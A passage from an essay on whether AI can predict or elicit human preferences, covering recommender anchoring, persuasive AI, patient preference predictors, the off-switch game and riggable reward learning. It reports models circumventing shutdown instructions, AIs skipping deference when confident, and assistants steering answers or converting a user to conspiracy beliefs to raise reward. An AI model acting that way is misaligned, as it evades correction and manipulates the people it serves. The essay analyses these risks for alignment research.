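| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, with the model's usual answers | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 personal answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding people's personal answers to their demographics barely improved the model's accuracy. It slightly improved the correlation, which measures how well the model predicted who would answer higher than whom. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality, also concludes that a model can have a low average error by predicting something close to the typical answer for everyone.

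The twins in the study by Park and colleagues did better, but they mostly answered questions about politics, religion and family, where many people have articulated values in Fischhoff's sense. Peng and colleagues included new situations in which more people would have had to construct an answer. This difference could explain the gap, but the two studies also used different personal information, models and measures, so we can't tell from this comparison whether it does.

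### When people see the prediction first

A prediction can also become accurate because the person sees it. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues showed this with recommender systems, which predict how much someone will like a film or a song. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), they concluded that the displayed rating acts as an anchor for a preference the viewer is constructing. Their earlier workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, details the three experiments.

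In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers told some of them that a recommender system had predicted they would rate it 1.5, and told others 4.5. The researchers had invented both numbers. Viewers who saw the low number before the episode rated it 2.78 on average, compared with 3.48 for those who saw the high number and 3.22 for those who saw none.

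The gap was about as large, 2.88 against 3.43, when viewers saw the number after the episode. So the number probably affected them while they were deciding on a rating, rather than changing how they experienced the show. When the researchers described the system as an early test version, the gap shrank to 0.25 points and was no longer statistically significant, so viewers weren't simply adjusting their ratings towards any number they saw.

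In the second experiment, the researchers raised or lowered some of a real recommender system's predictions by 1.5 points. People's ratings rose or fell with the altered predictions, while unaltered predictions had no clear effect. In the third, 61 people rated jokes next to predictions that the researchers had altered by up to 1.5 points. Each point of alteration moved people's ratings by about 0.35 points on average.

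Adomavicius and colleagues warn that showing people a predicted rating can make a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would give a film 3 stars without seeing a prediction, and the system predicts 4, an error of one star. If seeing the prediction pulls the viewer's rating 35 percent of the way toward it, the viewer will give 3.35 stars, and the error will fall to 0.65 even though the system has learned nothing.

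If the system then stores 3.35 as the viewer's taste, and the viewer remembers giving that rating, the two will agree perfectly next time. If the first prediction had been 2 stars, they would have agreed on 2.65 instead. This is a *self-fulfilling prediction*, and no one could tell from the agreement alone where it came from.

A company can measure this effect by hiding the prediction from a random share of users and comparing the system's errors for those users with its errors for everyone else. The errors for users who didn't see the prediction show how well the system predicts, and the difference between the groups shows how much of its apparent accuracy comes from influence. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), Adomavicius and colleagues found that graphical displays weakened this influence, but none of their designs removed it.

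### Influence without a displayed answer

An AI can shape a preference just by choosing what to ask about, even if it never shows a prediction. In 2003 Gerald Häubl and Kyle Murray tested this with a shopping agent, a program that asks customers what matters to them and recommends products. When the agent asked about a product feature, that feature counted for more in people's purchases, other things being equal. The effect could persist when people later chose without the agent.

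Suppose a laptop store's agent asks a customer about weight but not battery life. If she has no settled view of how the two compare, she may start to treat weight as more important and buy a light laptop. The agent would appear to have served her preference well. This resembles the compatibility effect, in which people gave more importance to a feature that matched the units of their answer, except that here the agent's influence continues after the question and affects what she buys.

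AI writing assistants can affect opinions in a similar way. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant whose suggestions favored one side, and they were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote without it. Their answers to a survey afterwards also shifted toward that side, though by less. In later experiments with 2,582 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that suggestions made during writing shifted attitudes more than reading similar text did. Warning people about the bias didn't prevent the shift. Like the voters who defended altered answers, these writers may have come to believe words that weren't entirely their own. The surveys came soon after the writing, so they don't show how long the new attitudes lasted.

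Studies of chatbots that openly argue a case give better evidence of how long the effects last. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with various language models. Conversations with the more persuasive models moved people's attitudes by roughly ten points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, a little over a third of the shift remained. A chatbot can cause such a shift without creating a preference. For example, someone who cares about poor families may turn against a tax after hearing that it would hurt them, without changing what they care about.

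A prediction can influence people who never see it, if somebody acts on it. A streaming service that predicts a viewer dislikes documentaries may stop offering them. The viewer then watches none, which seems to confirm the prediction. A liking for documentaries could stay undiscovered, like the fruits that players never bought in the game by Delaney and colleagues.

### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

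The case for predicting an answer instead of asking for it is strongest when the person can't answer. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that about a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults can't make their own decisions when important ones arise. Many have left no written instructions (an *advance directive*). A relative or other surrogate then has to judge what the patient would choose, and in hypothetical cases surrogates are wrong about a third of the time. Researchers use hypothetical cases because, as *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* points out, they can't check a guess against the wishes of a patient who can no longer express them.

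That 2007 paper proposed using statistics to help. A doctor might learn, for example, that 90 percent of similar people would want a breathing tube in the patient's situation. *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) developed the idea into a *patient preference predictor*. A representative sample of adults would consider 10 to 20 medical scenarios, and a statistical model would link their answers to characteristics such as age, education and religion.

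Rid and Wendler's argument rests on two findings. First, earlier research found that the average person's preferences predicted patients' choices about as well as surrogates did, so a model that also used individual characteristics should do better. Second, at least a third of surrogates find these decisions distressing, and many feel better when they believe they know what the patient wanted.

Critics replied that predicting a patient's choices from statistics about similar people doesn't respect the individual. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) by proposing to train a language model on material from the patient, which could include emails and health records. Other researchers have since used somewhat different methods to build a prototype that predicted up to 70.6 percent of choices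 correctly, similar to or slightly better than typical surrogates.

### The objection that there was no wish to predict

Funer and Hempeler argue that even a very accurate prediction differs from a preference the patient has formed, thought about and authorized others to use. They draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who described writing an advance directive as an act of self-determination as well as evidence of what someone wants. Predicting what a patient would have written can provide similar evidence, but it doesn't involve any such act by the patient.

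Doctors use a predictor when they don't know what the patient wanted, but the evidence on constructed preferences suggests that some of these patients may have had no preference to predict. Under *substituted judgment*, the usual standard for surrogates, the surrogate must choose what the patient would have decided in the current circumstances if able. If the patient never formed a wish, that may depend on how the doctor opens the imagined conversation. If different openings would have led to different answers, none of them is what the patient "would have wanted".

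Rid and Wendler aim for "considered" preferences, and plan to inform survey participants and warn them about common biases, which should reduce misunderstandings. But their scenarios describe a treatment by its burden and by the likelihood, quality and duration of its outcomes. Participants might answer differently if the scenarios described family visits or dependence on nurses instead. The survey could influence its participants as the shopping agent influenced its customers, and the predictor would then pass on that influence to patients who never took part.

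People's wishes can also change after they have formed. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in ways that were hard to predict.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply to their critics that a predictor should be compared with fallible surrogates, since no method can establish with certainty what a patient who can't answer would want. They propose testing predictors against competent people's answers to hypothetical cases and, where possible, the answers of people who are about to lose capacity. They think surrogates and doctors should normally consider the prediction along with other evidence.

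This is a good reply to anyone who would reject the predictor but trust a relative's guess, because the relative is also guessing at an answer the patient never gave. But it doesn't show that the patient had a wish, because a predictor could perfectly match the hypothetical answers of competent people even if they formed those answers during the test.

Earp and colleagues also overstate the technology's accuracy by citing a figure of about 85 percent for simulations built from interviews. That figure comes from an earlier version of the study by Park and colleagues, who divided the simulations' accuracy by how consistently people repeated their own answers. Interview simulations match 69.4 percent of answers in the current version, and the survey questions weren't about medical treatment.

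A predictor could still be useful within limits. If a patient spent years telling friends in messages that they never wanted to live permanently unconscious, a model that finds those messages has found a value the patient really held, and the family can read the messages themselves. When the trade-off is closer, doctors could run the predictor with several equivalent descriptions of the choice. If the predicted answer changes, they should hesitate to call either answer the patient's wish. The change might also come from the model, since irrelevant details such as the politeness of a prompt can affect a language model's output.

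For some patients, the prediction cannot be tested even in principle. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* considers young people who will never be able to make their own medical decisions, so there is no competent choice, past or future, to check a prediction against. The usual standard for patients who have never been competent is to choose what would benefit them most. Calling a model's output their preference could hide the fact that someone else is making that judgment.

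Other patients can still speak for themselves. Ballantyne and Style, whose criticisms Earp and colleagues answer, suggested that a predictor could fill in a draft advance directive for a person to approve or correct. The patient's approval would turn a guess into something they had authorized. But a person who reads that they would "probably refuse" a treatment has seen a prediction of their own answer, like the viewers who saw a rating before giving theirs. It would be safer if the patient wrote down a first answer before seeing the draft.

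## Working out what a more capable AI could still learn

Today's digital twins make many mistakes about the people they imitate, and better ones will make fewer. With enough data and skill, an AI could learn almost any fact about a person that leaves a trace in what they say or do. But more data and skill don't help where there is no fact yet about what the person wants. A small mathematical model called the off-switch game shows how the two situations differ.

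### When an AI should let a person decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI has a reason to let a person switch it off. An AI pursuing almost any goal has some reason to keep running because, as co-author Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) cites tests in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes got around a shutdown instruction to finish a task.

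The off-switch game is an assistance game with a single decision. Suppose an AI assistant could sign a newly retired man up for a year with a local choir. Let U be what this would be worth to him. The assistant is trying to do what is best for him, but it doesn't know U. It has three options:

1. **Act.** The assistant signs him up without asking, and he gets U.
2. **Switch itself off.** Nothing happens, and he gets 0.
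3. **Defer.** The assistant proposes the choir and waits. If he agrees, he gets U. If he switches the assistant off, he gets 0.

If the man knows U and chooses sensibly, he will agree when U is positive and refuse when it is negative. Deferring therefore gets him whichever is larger, U or 0. Before asking, the assistant can only calculate an average over the values of U it considers possible, written E. Deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average, and the better of the other two options is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is the difference:

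gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Say the assistant thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the man would like to join, which makes U +5, and a 40 percent chance that he wouldn't, which makes U −5. Then:

- acting is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−5) = 1
- switching itself off is worth 0
- deferring is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3

The gain from deferring is 3 − 1 = 2. The man's veto prevents a 40 percent chance of losing 5, which is an average loss of 2.

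Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the gain from deferring is never negative if the human chooses rationally, and that it is positive whenever the AI is unsure whether U is above or below zero. The assistant defers because the man's answer will reflect something he knows and it doesn't, so it needs no separate rule requiring obedience. If he decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 0.5, compared with 1 for acting.

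### The gain shrinks as the AI learns

The assistant might read the man's old messages and become more confident that he would like the choir. The table shows the effect on the gain.

| Probability that he would like it | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 4.9 | 4.95 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

When the assistant is 100 percent certain of the man's preferences, it still loses nothing by asking, but it no longer has a reason to. Benavoli and colleagues show that if asking has any downside, such as taking a minute of his time, an AI this certain will never ask.

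Human mistakes have a similar effect. If the man gives the wrong answer with probability ε, and the assistant thinks he would like the choir with a probability p of at least one half, deferring is worth 5p − 5ε and acting is worth 10p − 5. Deferring is better only if

ε < 1 − p

So the assistant should ask only if the man is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it is 60 percent confident, it should ask even if he answers wrongly a third of the time. If it is 99 percent confident, it should go ahead without asking if he errs more than once in a hundred answers. Going ahead can be sensible, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

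*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can remove the incentive to ask. In the paper's example, an assistant named Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so it is 90 percent sure that she would like the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is accurate. If there is more than about a 1.2 percent chance that her answer is misleading, Rob does better to book without asking. Neth points out that people mislead others about their preferences quite often, and sometimes mislead themselves.

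A better-informed AI may also avoid asking because it knows things the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where each side has private information, and finds that even an AI helping a perfectly rational human sometimes does best to avoid being switched off. For instance, an assistant that has seen a warning about a drug interaction might have no way to explain it before the patient decides. More communication never makes the pair worse off on average, but adding a limited amount can make the AI defer less.

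This matters most for a very capable AI, which could learn about people in many ways besides asking them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such an AI might disable its off switch, gather the information elsewhere, and decide on its own. If it were right about what the person wanted, the person would lose little. But an AI that is certain and wrong would be hard to correct. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over an AI's other tasks, so that it shuts down when told to, however certain it is.

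### The same game with an unformed value

In all of these versions, U has a value before anyone asks. Now suppose the man has never thought about joining a choir, and nothing about him yet settles whether he wants to. His view will form when the assistant asks and will last through the year. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

The assistant can ask a neutral question, such as "Would you like to join the choir or not?" It then has a 60 percent chance of hearing yes. Or it can ask a leading question, such as "You've always loved singing in the car, so shall I sign you up?" That raises the chance to 90 percent. A man who says yes comes to want to join and gets 5 from the year. One who says no doesn't want to, stays home and gets 0. If the assistant scores itself by the value he ends up with:

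- the neutral question is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3
- the leading question is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5

The assistant still defers, in the sense that it asks first and accepts a no. But it does better by asking the leading question.

A hidden value would have given it the opposite incentive. Suppose the man already knows whether he wants to join, with the same 60 percent chance that he does, and the leading question again gets a yes 90 percent of the time. If he wants to join, he always says yes. There is also a 30 percent chance that he doesn't want to join but says yes because the question makes it awkward to refuse, and then has a miserable year. The leading question is then worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × (−5) = 1.5, half as much as the neutral one.

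| The man's value | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 3 | 1.5 |
| Unformed | 3 | 4.5 |

A misleading yes is a bad result for the assistant when the man's value is hidden, because his real preference doesn't change and he has a bad year. But if he hasn't formed the value yet, the yes can't conflict with an earlier preference, so the assistant's calculation includes no penalty for asking a leading question. A designer who wants the assistant to ask neutrally has to add a rule against steering.

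The 60 percent also means something different in each case. If the value is hidden, the figure reflects the assistant's ignorance about this man, and more evidence about him would move it towards 0 or 100 percent. If the value is unformed, the figure reflects the likely effect of a particular question on him, and the assistant can change it by asking a different question.

Signing the man up without asking would also lead him to form a view, because he would get used to the choir or come to resent it. If 60 percent of people in his position came to like it, acting would be worth only 1, as before, so the assistant would ask. But if more than 95 percent came to like it, acting would be worth more than 4.5, beating even the leading question. The assistant would then have a reason not to ask, because people adapt so readily to what it decides for them.

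The usual argument for deferring doesn't cover these possibilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to a standard theorem about the value of information, which holds that people can't expect to make a worse decision by learning something for free first. Neth points out that the theorem assumes learning changes only a person's beliefs, not their options or utility function. He notes that Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants, and that Rob might have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy, but he sets this problem aside.

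### What would remain after perfect research

If an AI learned everything it could about the cancer patient without asking which drug they want, the gaps in its knowledge would depend on what kind of value the patient has.

If the value is hidden, the AI may already have found it. The patient might have told a friend in messages that they want the milder drug, or their reactions to earlier treatment might make it clear. One limit on inferring values from behavior matters for the off-switch game. An AI that only watches someone choose between recipes can learn how they rank them but not how much better one is than another, as Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon showed in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). From a ranking alone, the AI can't tell whether the retired man would lose 5 or 50 from an unwanted year in the choir, and a 40 percent chance of losing 50 would make signing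 him up a terrible gamble. But if the value is really there, the AI can find out more by asking a better question or looking elsewhere.

If the patient's value is unformed, the way they form it may still follow regular laws. The AI might learn which drug this patient would come to want after each of a hundred ways of opening the conversation. It could then predict every answer, and observing the patient more closely wouldn't tell it anything new about their preference between the drugs. But if the doctor asked which drug the patient wanted, the AI could only reply that it depended on how the conversation began, because its predictions don't establish which opening should count.

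In that situation, greater ability makes the problem worse. The assistant with the leading question succeeded only 90 percent of the time because it used the same wording on everyone. An AI that knew which wording would work on each person could get a yes from everyone who could be persuaded. Its score would approach 5, and people would have less and less influence over the outcome, even though it would still ask them every time.

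Asking the patient how they want to be asked may not settle which opening is right. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to a similar proposal, that designers resolve conflicts between values by appealing to *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about how to resolve such conflicts. Meta-preferences are values too, so people can have conflicting ones. Resolving those conflicts requires a further level of preferences, and so on, until someone makes an arbitrary choice.

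This shows that meta-preferences can settle some cases but not all. A patient may have felt for years that doctors should always give the figures first. An AI could learn this hidden value, and it would be a good reason to begin with the figures. But many patients will never have thought about the order of topics in a medical conversation, and their view may depend on how someone raises the subject. Kanwal and Tran similarly argue that an AI's goal remains underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences should count.

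The third possibility is that chance affects how the patient forms the value. John Zaller's account of survey answers, in which people respond with whatever considerations come to mind, allows for this. The AI might know that a certain opening leads the patient to choose the milder drug 60 percent of the time, and know everything else about the patient, but still be unable to predict their answer this afternoon. Its uncertainty then lasts until someone asks. Unlike the gain in the original game, the gain from asking doesn't shrink to zero as the AI improves, so even an extremely capable AI would have a reason to consult the person. It would also still have a reason to choose the opening most likely to produce the answer that scores best.

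An outside observer would find it hard to tell whether chance was involved. A patient's answer might seem random to an AI that doesn't know they slept badly, but predictable once the AI learns this. If better measurement showed that apparently random answers followed regular laws, the AI would no longer have a reason to wait for an answer, and it could bring about a particular one by changing the conditions that affect it.

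### A model of someone who can't compare two options

Benavoli and colleagues drop the off-switch game's assumption that preferences are complete, which brings something close to an unformed value into the game. Their human has two utility functions and no fixed way to combine them. When forced to choose between an option that does better on one function and an option that does better on the other, the human puts a weight w on the first function and 1 − w on the second, and w varies from one occasion to the next.

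Applied to the cancer patient, the first utility function could stand for length of life and the second for a clear head. Say the stronger drug is ahead by 6 on length of life and behind by 4 on a clear head. The patient picks the stronger drug if

6w − 4(1 − w) > 0

which means that w has to be above 0.4. If the weight is 0.5 on average and typically varies by about 0.1 (its standard deviation), the patient will pick the stronger drug about 84 percent of the time and the milder one about 16 percent. If one drug were ahead on both counts, they would pick it every time, whatever the weight. The people who repeatedly chose which of two patients should get a kidney showed the same pattern.

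Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person looks irrational to an AI that assumes everyone has a single utility function. The AI would conclude that the patient prefers the stronger drug and picks the milder one by mistake 16 percent of the time. If it were also certain of this conclusion, it would never defer to the patient, because asking would only give them a chance to make that mistake. But picking the milder drug isn't a mistake, because the patient was made to give a ranking they didn't have.

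Much of the harm here comes from the AI's certainty. In an earlier part of the paper, Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 humans with a single utility function who made occasional errors, and gave the AI 30 of each human's choices to learn from. AIs that kept track of their own uncertainty deferred in some cases, while an AI that used only its best guess about the human's utility never deferred.

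Benavoli and colleagues would handle incomplete preferences by letting people answer that they can't compare two options. The AI then learns both of the person's utility functions and keeps them separate. They prove that if the human is otherwise rational, no other move is clearly better than deferring, even for an AI that knows both functions exactly. They also argue that the usual way of collecting ratings for language models is flawed from the start because it makes raters pick one response over another.

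This improves on treating every reversal as an error, but it has limits. When neither drug is better on both counts, the result shows only that no other move is clearly better than deferring, not that the AI should defer, so the AI may be left without a decision. The model also assumes that the weight varies independently of how the AI asks. If the doctor's opening words could raise the average weight on length of life from 0.5 to 0.7, the patient would choose the stronger drug almost every time, compared with only about 16 percent of the time if they lowered it to 0.3. An AI that noticed this would be in the same position as the assistant with the leading question.

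### A person who is still learning what they like

Someone who doesn't know what they want may also have a preference they haven't discovered yet, and an AI can help a great deal in discovering it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how an AI can do this. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem about learning by trial and error, named after slot machines. Each machine pays out at its own fixed rate, and a player has to find the best one by trying them.

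In the assisted version, a human and a robot play together. Their situation is like that of a newcomer to a city and an assistant who books a café for her each morning. She suggests a café, the assistant books that one or another, and she finds out whether the coffee is good. The assistant never tastes the coffee, so has to work out what she liked from her next suggestion. Each café serves good coffee on a fixed share of days, so one café is best for her from the start, although neither of them knows which.

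Chan and colleagues proved that a robot can help even without seeing the rewards. If the human most often suggests the option that has done best so far, the robot can make sure every option gets enough tries, and the pair will settle on the best one in the long run. This corrects for people never trying the options they underrate.

They also ran simulations with four options and 50 rounds, using several simple strategies in place of real people. In one, the human repeats a choice that has just paid off and otherwise switches at random. This is a poor way to play alone, because the human abandons good options after a single bad result, but from it the robot can work out exactly what happened in the last round. With the robot's help, the pair averaged only 3.5 points less than they would have earned by always choosing the best option. The best strategy without help fell 3.2 points short of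 the same benchmark.

The robot did harm when it assumed that the human already knew what they liked. One simulated human chose the option with the best record 90 percent of the time and a random one otherwise. A robot that understood this strategy raised the total reward by 2.13 points, but one that assumed the human had a settled preference and was sometimes slightly careless in choosing lowered it by 3.95. For four of the five learning strategies, a robot that made this false assumption was worse than no robot. An assistant that makes the same mistake might keep booking the first café the newcomer liked, so she would never find the one she would like best.

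These were simulated players, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real people may learn in other ways. A more important limit for elicitation is that the payout rates never change. If the newcomer has no taste in coffee yet, she may come to like whatever she drinks most often. The assistant would then help form her taste by sending her to every café. She would end up asking for the same café every morning, just as someone who had discovered an existing preference would, so the assistant couldn't tell the two cases apart from her requests alone.

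*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) presents a model in which the payouts can change. A person has one of many possible reward functions at any given moment, and the AI's actions can influence which one. The same cup of coffee can then be worth 1 to the newcomer under her January reward function and 5 under her June one. This model describes her better than the bandit model does, but it doesn't determine which of the two reward functions the assistant should use when choosing where to send her.

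### Whether dispositions already settle the matter

The best reply is that people have dispositions even where they have no formed values, and that an AI can know those dispositions. Salt is soluble before anyone drops it in water. Similarly, it may already be true of the cancer patient that they would want the milder drug if they thought about it. On this view, an AI that knew the patient well enough could learn what they want before they do, and calling the value "unformed" would only mean that nobody had looked closely enough.

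Part of this reply is right. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values have a rational structure, so an AI can infer some of them from others. Suppose the patient wants above all to be at their daughter's wedding in fifteen months. They have never compared the two drugs, but only the stronger one gives more than fifteen months on average, so the AI can work out which drug serves what they care about most. The answer follows from values the patient already has, although they haven't yet drawn the conclusion. An AI that reasons well could therefore find answers in many cases where people hesitate or contradict themselves.

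The same paper raises a harder case, that of someone who smokes only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health. It leaves open whether an AI should help this person do what they want now or what they would want if they knew the truth. Either way, the AI knows that the smoker would stop wanting to smoke if it corrected the belief. Correcting beliefs doesn't help with a patient who already understands both drugs but is disposed to want the stronger one if one topic comes up first and the milder one if the other does. Both dispositions are real, and an AI that knew about both would have made no mistake and would have nothing more to learn about which drug the patient wants.

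Dispositions can settle the question when they all point the same way. Suppose an AI could accurately predict how the patient would respond to twenty fair ways of opening the conversation. If they would choose the milder drug after all twenty, it would be pedantic to deny that they prefer it just because nobody has asked them yet. If they would choose it after eleven and the stronger drug after nine, the AI can report those numbers, but the majority isn't a preference the patient has, because a different list of twenty openings could have reversed it.

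A defender of the reply could say that what the patient really wants is what they would choose when rested, fully informed and in no hurry. This rules out many bad ways of asking, and may be enough to produce a single answer for some patients. But even a fully informed person has to hear the facts in some order, and two calm, careful conversations could still lead to different choices. Months of reflection might remove the differences, though a few rounds of pricing noises or trading lottery tickets can't show whether they would. Where differences remained, someone would have to decide which kind of reflection counted, just as someone had to decide how much weight to give each opening.

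The reply is weaker still if chance plays a part. A fair coin has a disposition to land heads half the time, but there is no hidden fact about how it would have landed in a toss that never happened. A patient may likewise have a 60 percent tendency to choose the milder drug after a certain opening, with no fact about what they would have said if the doctor had asked yesterday.

The disagreement is partly about what to call a value. If every disposition is a value, the patient already has values about the two drugs, but they conflict. An AI can avoid the dispute by telling the doctor which conversations would lead the patient to choose each drug. If it says only that the patient wants the milder one, it has decided for itself which conversations to count.

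## Keeping an AI from steering the answer it learns from

The assistant that asked the retired man a leading question about the choir scored well because it judged itself by an answer it had helped to produce. Developers often learn a reward function from people first and then train an AI to pursue it. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse what can go wrong when an AI instead learns the reward function while pursuing it. Such an AI can raise its score by changing what people tell it.

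### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Banking is the easier goal, so a child who adopts it gets a reward of 10, while one who adopts medicine gets 1. How far the child can steer depends on what the parents would say:

- If the parents always agree, and the child doesn't know which career they favor, asking either one reveals a fact that the child can't change. This learning is *uninfluenceable*.
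- If each parent is equally likely to name either career, whatever the other would say, the child has a 50 percent chance of each goal no matter whom they ask. This learning is *unriggable*, because the child can't push it in one direction on average. But it is still influenceable, since when the parents disagree, the goal depends on which of them the child asks.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the learning is *riggable*. The child picks a goal by picking a parent.

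More formally, let P(R | π) be the probability that an AI ends up with reward function R if it follows plan π. Learning is unriggable if the average reward function, which is the sum of

P(R | π) × R

over all the possible reward functions, is the same for every plan.

Every uninfluenceable learning process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that if the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function.

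An AI can still exploit an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays chess as White or Black, and the AI earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it earns its reward when its opponent wins. Each reward function is still equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the AI will make the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

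The choir example is riggable because the assistant's choice of question affects which goal it is likely to learn. It has a 60 percent chance of learning the goal of getting the man into the choir if it asks the neutral question, and a 90 percent chance if it asks the leading one.

### Doing worse by every standard

A learner that can rig the process may even choose a course of action that is worse under every reward function it is considering. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career follows.

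| | Worth to a future banker | Worth to a future doctor | Goal the child adopts | Child's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father would score one point higher than asking the mother under both the banker and doctor reward functions. The child still asks the mother, because asking her scores 9 and asking the father scores 1, even though those two scores come from different reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues proved that the best plan for an unriggable learner never makes this kind of sacrifice, in which the learner chooses an option that is worse under every reward function. They also proved that every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice under some relabeling of its reward functions.

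A learner may also avoid asking at all. In a simulation on a small grid, money lay one step from the learner in one direction and a stethoscope one step in the other. Both parents were certain to say "doctor", and the learner could predict this. But until it asked, its rules counted each career as half right. It therefore walked to the money and credited itself with 4.9 points (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step). By the reward function its parents would have named, it earned −0.1.

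Armstrong and colleagues propose giving the AI a goal that its actions can't affect. For example, the AI could be told to pursue whatever goal someone would have written and put in an envelope if nobody had switched the AI on. The AI could still write its own message, but it would learn nothing from doing so about what the person would have written.

### Scoring by a reference question

We can do the same for the choir, with the neutral question in place of the envelope. Whatever the assistant asks, it scores the result by how the man would have answered the neutral question.

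Suppose the leading question turns 0.3 of the 0.4 "no" answers into "yes". By the neutral question's standard, a year in the choir is worth −5 to a man who agrees only because of the wording. The neutral question still scores 3, but the leading question's score falls from 4.5 to

0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × (−5) = 1.5

so the incentive has reversed. These are the same scores as for a hidden value, because this method treats the neutral answer as though it had been in the man's head all along.

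But someone has to choose the reference question. "Would you like to join the choir or not?" sounds neutral, and so does "Would you rather join the choir or keep your Tuesday evenings free?" Suppose the second question gets a yes only 30 percent of the time, and anyone who says yes to it would also say yes to the other two. The scores then depend on which question serves as the reference:

| Reference question | Score for "join or not" | Score for "choir or free evenings" | Score for the leading question |
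|---|---|---|---|
| "Join or not" | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "Choir or free evenings" | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| The leading question | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Each question gets the highest score in its own row, so a company could make its assistant look honest by choosing the leading question as the reference. If the man's value is hidden, we could compare the possible reference questions with what he really wants and keep the most accurate one. If his value is unformed, there is nothing yet to compare them with. Suppose he would say yes to "join or not" and no to "choir or free evenings". Whoever picks the reference then partly decides whether joining counts as good for him.

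The grid simulations required a similar choice. When each parent was equally likely to name either career, the learner asked the father because he was closer, and expected to earn 5.2 points on average. Armstrong and colleagues had made asking the mother the default, so her answer counted as correct, and by that standard the learner earned only 2.45. If they had made asking the father the default, the learner's plan would have been fine.

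*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes designing training and questions so that people's comparisons fit the formula the algorithm assumes. People who received such training conformed closely to the formula. The paper assumes that this doesn't change a person's underlying reward function. That is plausible for someone who already knows what they want, but someone who hasn't yet formed a value has no underlying answer to preserve.

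### Eight rules for whose preferences count

The same choice comes up when preferences change over months. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If an AI shows him some anyway, he comes to believe them and wants more. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. Over three or more rounds, an AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur gets the highest total by converting him.

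The numbers alone don't show that this is wrong. They could equally describe a reluctant pupil who comes to love the piano. The paper compares eight rules for deciding which preferences an AI should serve:

| Rule | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Converting Bob pays |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Converting Bob pays even in a single round, because his earlier objections don't count |
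| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Can lock people into old preferences, or into a life they come to hate |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on improving them, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, as long as they develop as they would have without the AI | Often allows only inaction |
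| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Some manipulation pays at once, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that someone has judged correct | Someone must make that judgment, and pursuing the result can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, none of which may rank the AI's conduct below inaction | Often allows only inaction |

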